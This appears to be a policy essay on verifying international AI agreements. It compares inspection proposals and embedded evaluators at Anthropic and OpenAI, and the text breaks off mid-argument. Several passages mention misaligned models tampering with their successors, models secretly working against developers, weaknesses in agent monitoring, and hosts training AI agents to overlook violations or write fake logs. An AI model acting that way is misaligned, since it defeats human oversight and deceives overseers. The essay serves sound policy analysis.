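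Proponents' estimates of how long the rest would take depend on how much new hardware it needs. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, and a full system for data centers a few years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years. These estimates may be optimistic, since CargoScan, a much simpler machine, did not start working until almost 21 months after the inspectors arrived.

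Several important parts do not exist yet. Cankaya knows of no version of the gateway's message-removing component with its logic fixed in hardware, which would be harder to hack. No one has shown that response times can reveal which server is holding a piece of data. Nobody has yet built a complete prototype for security experts to attack.

### What each level of access could establish

The table below applies these methods to the four promises. It assumes the recording equipment works as designed, and it covers only sites the inspectors know about. "Full reading" means inspectors can also read the company's code and internal logs. They would still need committed records, because a host could show them false logs.

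| Promise | Physical access only | Physical access and committed records | Full reading of code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Good evidence from counts, seals and random rechecks | Slightly better, since the records may reveal undeclared chips at work | Little more |
| Training limit | An upper bound on computing, useful mainly at small sites or where slow connections separate the chips | Potentially strong evidence, if the records cover the traffic between chips | Better understanding of unusual jobs |
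| Research ban | Almost nothing | Some evidence of which models ran and what they did, but little about the researchers' own work | The best evidence available, though inspectors must still judge who directed the research |
| Safety tests | Almost nothing beyond seeing that a test took place | Good evidence that the agreed tests ran, and that the company is using the model it tested | Also some evidence of whether the tests were any good |

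## How much access do current proposals ask for?

Supporters of inspection disagree widely about how much inspectors should see, and four proposals cover most of the range. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would have an international agency examine a few racks at the largest sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put American and Chinese inspectors in every sizable AI data center. Plan A, the course recommended in AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (July 2026), would also tap the data passing through the chips and make AI research public. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes furthest, proposing "whole-lab inspection," in which a rival's inspectors could read a company's code and its employees' messages.

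| Proposal | Who inspects | Where | What they may see | If a host refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | An international agency, probably without China | The largest clusters | Randomly chosen racks | It gets no more advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | The chips, plus the code and data of larger training runs | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
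| *AI 2040* | Auditors from both sides, and in part the public | Nearly all AI data centers | Data passing through the chips, and all research | The other side can destroy its computing power |
| AI Frontiers | American and Chinese inspectors | Frontier companies and their data centers | Hardware, messages, work logs, code and records of chip use | Export controls and sabotage |

The proposals that ask for less access generally depend more on technology. Belfield's inspectors can see so little because monitoring is meant to rely mostly on features in the chips. Scher and colleagues think that features secure against a capable state would take another two to five years to develop. AI Frontiers needs no such features, because its inspectors would read the records themselves. A host that wanted an agreement before the chip features were ready would therefore have to show a rival many of its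 secrets.

### A few racks at the largest sites

Belfield models the proposed agency on the IAEA, which took thirteen years after its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections. Visits to data centers would be the last of five stages, after governments had tested frontier models, agreed on standards and tried monitoring chips remotely. In one form of remote monitoring, the agency sends a cryptographic puzzle to a random chip. A late answer may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. During visits, inspectors would check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring features.

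Belfield keeps the visits narrow to protect trade secrets, and notes that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing its own secrets. But the puzzle shows only whether a chip is busy, and a busy chip could be answering customers' questions. An inspector could confirm that the feature was intact and still not know what the chip had been doing.

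A state that the agency did not find compliant could not import advanced chips. Belfield expects this threat to work because chips go out of date so quickly that no state could rely on a stockpile for long. The threat would matter to importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield says could resent it, but it would matter less to the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, or to China, which American export controls already cut off from the best ones. Belfield answers that the scheme would at least offer China a way to regain access to those chips.

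Even so, Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fear of Chinese spying. Such an agency could reassure the allies about one another, but the United States and China would know no more about each other than before.

Some critics object that an IAEA for AI makes no sense because software is intangible. Belfield agrees that the finished model is intangible, but replies that training it takes enormous amounts of equipment and power. This reply was stronger in 2024, when Belfield used 10²⁶ operations as the mark of a frontier training run and thought that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ might be possible by 2030. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that took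 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 10²⁵ in 2026. Belfield concedes that better algorithms would weaken the case. Inspectors who visited only the largest clusters could now miss the training of an important model.

### Inspectors who must approve the run

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe to do so. Their draft therefore bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². At the chip speed assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would reach the approval limit in about four minutes and the ban limit in about seven hours. No schedule of visits could enforce these limits, so the draft relies on continuous on-site monitoring.

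Article V gives states 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their current owners. States would update their register of chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until someone certified their destruction, which would prevent states from shipping good chips away as scrap.

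Under Article VII, inspectors, cameras and sensors could monitor these sites continuously. If the treaty's technical body could not tell whether some chips complied with the rules, the host would have to switch them off, and inspectors could confirm that they stayed off. Sites sensitive for national security could have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to less of the building. Scher and colleagues say this would make the treaty easier to accept but might make it look unfair. The exception would also give a host a reason to call a site sensitive.

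Article IV gives inspectors their greatest power. Before any run between the two limits, the developer must hand over its training code and data for review. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They may not take data or storage devices away, but the technical body can ask for copies of the model, including the finished one. For runs of this size, the inspectors would see almost as much as AI Frontiers proposes, although the companies' most valuable models would mostly be above the upper limit.

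To check the ban on research, Article IX adds interviews with researchers and allows American and Chinese auditors to work inside selected high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers. If each interview took one interviewer half a day, about 23 full-time interviewers could interview every researcher twice a year. Getting honest answers would be harder than staffing the interviews, partly because a researcher's home state may oversee the interview.

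The draft is weakest where a host refuses to cooperate. Under Article X, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, up to 20 times a year. But every member of the treaty's Executive Council must agree to the inspection, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. It could also veto the technical body's decisions, probably including an order to switch off chips. The INF treaty's commission had the same weakness.

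After a veto, the other side would have to rely on its own intelligence, on whistleblowers (to whom the treaty offers asylum) and on Article XII, which lets a state act on credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence. The state should normally start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but as a last resort it may use cyberattacks or military force against the chips. Two governments that both wanted the treaty to last would have plenty of ways to reassure each other, but if one stopped wanting it, the other might soon have to choose between sanctions and an attack.

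Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI, holding back some useful technology and risking leaks of secrets, and that governments do not yet want it. They think racing toward superintelligence would be worse.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes a technical assumption that may already be out of date. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence by much. The draft therefore concentrates on new training and lets states keep using old models. Less than a year later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. Scher and colleagues say that checking what an existing model is doing is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. An agreement signed now would probably need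 more access than their draft provides.

### Tapped cables and open research

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. They would then make sure all chips go to secure data centers that both sides can audit. Auditors and inspectors would also check that chip companies sell only to licensed customers.

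In the scenario, taps on the optical cables inside data centers would let governments read inference workloads. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that this would expose AI users as well as developers. The scenario would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalent chips worldwide to serve consumers without keeping any record of their requests. Another 100 million could offer partial privacy, and up to 100 billion would offer none. At those limits, about one chip in a thousand would offer full or partial privacy. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work if the protected share were much larger, and that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives.

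Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan against critics who called its chip rules a "global panopticon." A register of chips seems like fairly ordinary regulation, but a tap that lets officials read what people ask an AI is much more intrusive. A company's customers might object to the tap even if the company did not.

The plan's most unusual feature is that AI research would be open to everyone. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* favors this because people could learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. In one scene, a Chinese company in 2031 gets promising results with AI that learns on the job. Companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice, and American regulators want the method banned. After bargaining, threats and yelling between the US president and Xi Jinping, both countries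 ban it.

Open research would remove one reason to keep foreign inspectors out, since they could not steal what a company had already published. Companies would still need to protect the weights of more advanced models, because the plan bans releasing them for public download. Someone would also have to check that companies were publishing everything by comparing their publications with their internal records, which is close to what AI Frontiers proposes.

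One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement wanted the opposite arrangement, in which Chinese officials and researchers would be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, but publishing advanced AI research would be a serious crime. The reader hoped this would slow the spread of dangerous ideas. Another commenter asked what would happen if the laboratories discovered a very efficient recipe for superintelligence, since both governments would know it and each could use it in secret. One of the scenario's authors replied that restrictions on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to a stricter plan if governments wanted one and someone could limit the harm.

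### What "trustless" leaves to trust

Supporters describe Plan A as "trustless," meaning that neither side could break the deal. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both governments would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the rules for classifying work and judging evidence. They would also have to trust each other not to use the inspections for spying.

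Some kinds of trust are easier to replace with checks than others. Inspectors can compare a declaration with the chip makers' sales records, and each side can bring its own instruments. It is much harder to check whether an inspector also works for an intelligence service.

Friedman's more serious point is that monitoring can help show that a state has broken an agreement, but gives the state no reason to stay in one as technology, leaders and relative power change. The INF Treaty supports this view. Its inspections worked well while both governments wanted the treaty, but could not save it when they no longer did.

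Friedman reports that individual authors in the project give its plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They estimate a 48% chance that the agreement, once made, would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The plan calls for declarations and new equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power, and for moving from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Yet the project lists physical inspection among the areas of necessary work that have not started or are behind schedule.

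To deal with cheating, Plan A leaves each side able to destroy the other's computing power, at the risk of losing its own. Its scenario places Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman warns that someone could be tempted to seize or sabotage such exposed sites, or to strike first during a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling a dispute before it reaches that stage. In the discussion below the essay, its author argues that radar can show that a missile is in the air, but an alarm about AI would come from experts who often disagree.

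The scenario author who replied had considered adding more structure but thought it best to leave the details open. The author said that openness and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement on the present even without a procedure, and that the team would welcome a better idea. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the plan to no agreement at all, but it does not help an inspector who has just been refused entry. At Votkinsk, the Americans who were refused a scan could open the canister, photograph the train and protest. Inspectors at a data center would need similar small remedies, or heads of state would have to handle every refusal.

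Friedman would start with much less: narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, and a third party to settle disputes. Inspectors would have managed access to declared civilian clusters. This would leave military work unchecked, but governments could learn whether inspection works before depending on it.

### Reading everything

AI Frontiers argues that the engineering problems exist mainly because everyone assumes the host must keep its secrets. If inspectors could see everything, nobody would need sealed rooms or secure chips. It says most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments and computing jobs. A company would only have to give inspectors read-only access to these records. Inspectors would also work beside the staff, question them and examine the hardware.

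With this access, inspectors could check rules that the other proposals would struggle to enforce. To enforce a ban on autonomous research, they would check whether the jobs using the most computing power were making AI more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents worked unattended and make sure that a person started each training run. To enforce limits on post-training, they would look at which skills the training data targeted and measure how much the model improved. They might allow training in medicine, for example, or training that made the model harder to misuse.

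Much of this argument is sound, because the hardest problems in checking a training run come from not being able to see it. But it is less clear that inspectors could read enough. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical employees who each send 50 messages a day. At 15 seconds per message, 35 inspectors working six hours a day could read them all. Suppose the company also runs 10,000 AI agents that each write 100,000 words of work logs a day. An inspector who reads 250 words a minute would finish 90,000 words in six hours, so reading all the logs would take about 11,000 inspectors.

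Inspectors could enforce a training limit by reviewing only the largest jobs. A site with 100,000 chips performs about 10²⁶ operations a month. At most 1,000 jobs could each use more than 0.1% of that, and about 15 inspectors could review them all at two hours each. Any job they skipped would be smaller than about 10²³ operations, so a host would have to split a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations into at least 100 pieces to avoid review. AI Frontiers' approach therefore looks practical for this purpose, provided the list of jobs is accurate.

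The ban on autonomous research is harder to enforce because much of the evidence would be in the agents' logs, and inspectors would need AI to read those. AI Frontiers suggests using the company's own agents or trusted ones from outside. A host could train its own agents to overlook a violation. An outside system would need access to the company's secrets, and the host would want proof that the system was not sending them to the inspectors' government. An AI reader that both governments trusted would be a new invention, so the claim that inspection needs none is more convincing for the training limit than for the research ban.

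### Could the host fake the records?

A company's logs are fairly believable today because it keeps them for its own use and would gain little by falsifying them. Under inspection, the company or its government might have a strong motive to do so. Read-only access would prevent the inspectors, but not the host, from changing the records.

A large deception would be hard to keep up because the host would have to keep its job logs, code, messages and electricity use consistent for months, and everyone involved would have to tell the same story. Scher and colleagues note that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors. With that many people, someone might talk, and an inspector who ate lunch with them every day might notice when a team stopped discussing its work.

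A small deception would be easier. Thirty loyal people could use a separate messaging system and falsely record a few thousand chips as serving customers. AI could write months of plausible messages and notes for them. Recomputing samples of the work could expose this, but the equipment to do so is not ready.

AI Frontiers compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without the air traffic controller noticing. The comparison fits a run that occupies most of a data center, which whole-lab inspection would probably catch. Such inspection could miss a small project that the host's government had planned from the start.

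### Would a company let them in?

AI Frontiers expects companies to lose little by admitting a rival state's officials, because it thinks states can steal their secrets anyway. It also argues that a country that refused would struggle to protect its AI projects from theft or sabotage. Rivals could slow those projects with export controls, attacks on chip suppliers or tampering with training runs. These threats put pressure on governments, which would then have to persuade or compel companies to admit the officials.

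The article cites the precedent of American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases, and concludes that inspectors could certainly check work logs. But inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build one, while they would learn a good deal about how to build a company's models from its code and logs. At Votkinsk, the Soviets let the Americans X-ray only part of a missile's second stage.

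The article credits Dan Hendrycks with suggesting the premise of whole-lab inspection. A year earlier, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, he and his co-authors had preferred AI inspectors to human ones. AI Frontiers treats human inspectors partly as a way to gain time, perhaps many years, for the two countries to develop better tools. Those tools could protect a company's later discoveries, but the other country's inspectors would still remember what they had already read.

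## What have outsiders working inside AI companies been able to see?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices and study internal data. These evaluators are the nearest thing so far to resident observers at a frontier AI company. At Anthropic, access to unpublished material has already changed what outsiders concluded about the company's safety. But the companies choose the evaluators, decide what they can see and can remove evidence from their reports.

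Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A company's own staff may use a model for months before the public does, and in that time a model with the wrong aims could tamper with its successor. Testing the model also does not show whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs, which an evaluator can check only from inside the company.

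### Six outsiders at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees now have workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It would instead show the evidence to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they could.

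*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information. METR relies on donations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models.

Anthropic's second arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, is more commercial. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. It also says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more reason than a charity to stay on good terms with AI developers.

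### What access changed

The effect of seeing more is clearest in a review that METR staff wrote without the new access. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' dangers and keeps a fuller version for internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

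A reader of the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was, even if nothing in the report was false. Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it did neither.

A longer investigation came closer to what an inspector enforcing a research ban would have to do. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal figures on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

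The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If an agreement forbade AI to speed up research by more than half, the low end of that range would comply and the high end would clearly not, so the team could not have said whether the company was complying, even though Anthropic cooperated. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the investigators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, but more access might not have resolved the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations,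 and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

Access was still useful. In METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but they thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. An international inspectorate might likewise report that a host was approaching a limit without being able to prove a violation.

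### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the acceleration but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company told METR it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

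In November the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

This is a discouraging precedent for international inspection. Anthropic would not show the evidence to Britain's parliament, even though Britain is an American ally whose government already tests the company's models. A rival government that relied on a joint inspectorate could, like the committee, have to take a conclusion on trust. If it sent its own inspectors instead, they would see the information that Anthropic wants to keep from competitors.

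Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterward.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations, each with a narrower task.

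| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning (training on scored tasks) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
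| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior are | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can study a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person beforehand. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace.

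OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's unreleased models, where the most serious problems may appear first. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that executives have not resolved. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

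Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Publication may also be delayed, because the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

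NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but he thinks the four organizations are good choices and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He also says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Even on short visits, outsiders can find problems a company has missed. METR reports that in three weeks, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, discovered several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

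Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so that readers can see the limits of what it knows. A treaty inspectorate could usefully do the same, much as the IAEA reports when it cannot verify a declaration. Apollo's rule on conversations would do harm in a treaty, because one advantage of a resident over a visitor is hearing informal conversation, such as at lunch, and most of that advantage would disappear if the host had to confirm every remark before an inspector could report it.

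### Friends of the host

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

The first complaint is based on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. To its credit, METR has a policy on conflicts of interest and discloses the ones it cannot remove, but the friendships remain. The field is small, and most people who understand how frontier models work have worked at an AI company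 or know people who do.

METR's reports so far look independent. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about monitoring and the warning threshold, and it told readers how much evidence was missing. But it has not yet had to report something that could block the release of a profitable model, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

### Inspectors the host cannot dismiss

American regulators have decades of experience with resident inspectors who have legal authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and now has them at every operating plant, normally at least two per site, or over 100 people across more than 50 sites. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The owner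 also pays fees that cover much of the cost of regulation, but the government sets the fees, so the owner cannot use them as leverage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits inspectors to seven years at one plant to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. Inspectors can still fail to recognize a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Congress's General Accounting Office concluded in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known of warning signs, including acid deposits that clogged air filters, but had not realized what they meant.

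Banks have far more resident observers. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that about 110 examiners from two federal regulators worked inside JPMorgan Chase, compared with METR's six at Anthropic. Yet the regulators had put none of them in the offices of the investment unit whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that one examination team had lost much of its knowledge of that unit when it was reorganized in 2011. Rotating examiners helps keep them independent of the bank, but it can do similar damage because new examiners don't know where to look.

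The clearest case of a captive examiner was at Riggs Bank in Washington, which held accounts for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. A Senate investigation in 2004 found that the government's lead examiner there had acted more like an advocate for the bank than an independent regulator. He had advised against formal action over its weak controls on money laundering, then took a job at the bank. Congress responded that year by making senior examiners wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they had examined. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors also include cooling-off periods.

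### What changes when the resident is foreign

| Resident | Who sends them | What they can see | Can the host end the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspector | The regulator | The whole plant | No |
| Bank examiner | The regulators | The bank's records and staff | No |
| AI evaluator | An outside organization that the company has invited | What the company agrees to show | Yes |
| INF inspector | The rival government | The exits and perimeter | Only by breaking or leaving the treaty, while the right to monitor lasted |

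The first two kinds of resident have wide access and a secure post because host and inspector are under the same government. A plant owner who locks out an inspector can lose the license to operate, and an inspector who sells the owner's secrets can go to prison. Neither threat works well across a border, because no foreign inspectorate can withdraw an American company's license, and inspectors with the legal protection the INF teams had would be hard to prosecute.

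AI evaluators are also bound by the host's law, mostly through contracts, and the company can end the arrangement if it goes badly. That makes the company more willing to give generous access at the start. A treaty would have to remove the host's right to dismiss inspectors, because a host planning to cheat would use it. The company would then have good reason to bargain harder over every document it had to show. The generous access Anthropic gave METR is therefore weak evidence of what it would show Chinese officials.

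Evaluators also ask a different question from treaty inspectors. METR and Anthropic both want to know whether a model is dangerous, and a company that hid a dangerous model from its evaluators would also put itself at risk. A treaty inspector asks whether the company or its government is deliberately breaking a promise, and the people answering may gain by lying. METR's methods depended heavily on figures that Anthropic supplied. Those methods would transfer best to checking promises about safety tests, which are closest to METR's current work. For the other promises, and even for whole-lab inspection, inspectors would need some way to confirm that the host's figures were genuine.

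A foreign resident would probably be less likely than the examiner at Riggs to become captive. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory could hardly hope for a job there, and would have colleagues and superiors at home who expected skepticism. The pressure might instead come from those superiors, because a government that has staked its reputation on an agreement may not want to hear that the other side is cheating. Washington showed how much room a government has to soften its inspectors' reports when it called the CargoScan refusal an "ambiguity."

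## What could a foreign inspector learn, and how far can access be limited?

An inspector's government may want to learn more from a posting than whether the host is complying with the treaty. Even an honest inspector will remember things the treaty doesn't cover, and the host has to assume that a rival's engineers and spies will ask about them.

### What the host could lose

The table lists what a foreign inspector at an AI site could expose, roughly from most to least harmful.

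| What is exposed | Why it matters | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival that copies them has the finished model | Access to the company's computers |
| A device left behind | It could go on collecting information after the inspector leaves | Unwatched time near the equipment |
| Training methods | They help a rival build all its later models | Code, documents and conversation |
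| Staff | An employee whom a rival recruits could supply any of the above | Months of daily contact |
| Site layout and security | The host would have to change its precautions once outsiders knew them | Walking around |
| Hardware and network design | A rival could copy an efficient arrangement | Looking at the racks and cables |

Knowledge of a site could also help an attacker.

Model weights are the worst thing a host could lose to an inspector, but they are also one of the easier things to protect. Nobody can memorize two terabytes of weights, so a host can greatly reduce the risk of theft by keeping inspectors off its computers and searching their bags. Searches cannot stop an inspector from remembering a training method, which may be short enough to state in a sentence.

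Anthropic's Kaplan ranks better algorithms as the largest recent factor in AI progress, and the more progress depends on them, the more an inspector's glimpse of a method is worth. For a rival with 100,000 chips, learning a method that halves the computing a model needs would be as good as getting another 100,000 chips, which would have cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the rival would reach an equal saving in seven or eight months anyway. But a resident observer might also hear about the next method.

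### Walking through the machine hall

Harack and colleagues think hosts have little to fear from an inspector walking through a data center. Using only their senses, inspectors would notice the layout of the building, the chips and the connections between them, which is what they came to check. The INF inspectors worked in much more sensitive places, and the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed on rules for them.

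This argument is convincing for weights and training methods, which an inspector can't see by walking through the facility. It is less convincing for the location and number of chips, which armed forces may want to hide. It also applies better to a visitor than to a resident who spends two years among the technicians. Harack and colleagues also warn that a state could abuse challenge inspections by asking to see a place for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A walk through the facility is harmless largely because it reveals so little beyond the chip count.

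Physical inspection would achieve more if governments agreed to switch the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that governments wanting to pause training now would probably have to turn off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check. The host would lose the use of its computers, but an inspector who confirms that a rack has no power learns almost nothing about how its owner trains models.

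### Are the secrets safe now?

AI Frontiers reaches a similar conclusion about the harm from inspection for the opposite reason, arguing that states can steal the secrets anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government could bribe or coerce some of them, break into the company's networks, or tamper with hardware before delivery. The article predicts that the secrets of any country racing ahead would soon leak to its rival.

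If this were entirely true, inspections would give away no new secrets. Harack and colleagues make the same point in general terms: once intelligence agencies have found out everything an inspector might learn by accident, there is nothing more to reveal. But a state that could reliably read its rival's secrets would also know whether the rival was cheating, and would hardly need inspectors. The article must therefore mean that states can steal some secrets, some of the time. An inspector with a login would still learn more, sooner and at less risk, and could confirm which stolen documents were genuine.

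The article's argument is based on how companies work rather than on known thefts, so it is hard to judge how much has leaked. The companies behave as if they still have something to protect. Anthropic withheld evidence from Britain's parliament to avoid helping other developers. It also believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, which would be surprising if they all had its methods. Shared access would also favor whichever country was behind.

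### When openness makes a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the openness needed to catch cheating can also make the host vulnerable. In their view, this is why states often refuse to let inspectors in, even though inspections can answer the fear of cheating that seems to make agreements to limit weapons so rare.

Their model has two states, a host that might arm in secret and an inspecting state that wants to stop it. In each period they bargain over something they both want. The inspecting state can offer a share or start a conflict, which may mean a war, sanctions or an arms race. The host decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to arm in secret. Admitting inspectors makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also give the inspecting state information that would help it in a conflict.

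A deal has to meet two conditions. The first is that the host must expect to lose by cheating. In the simplest case, where the punishment for cheating is that the deal ends, this means

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one, and *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict. Secret arming costs the host *k* and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. Until it succeeds, the inspecting side has a chance τ of detecting it, and after that everyone can see it. *W* is what the host can expect once it is armed, and *V* is what it can expect without a deal. The left side of the condition is what the host risks by cheating, and the right side is what it might gain. The condition sets a minimum for τ.

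The second condition is that neither side should do better by breaking the deal openly:

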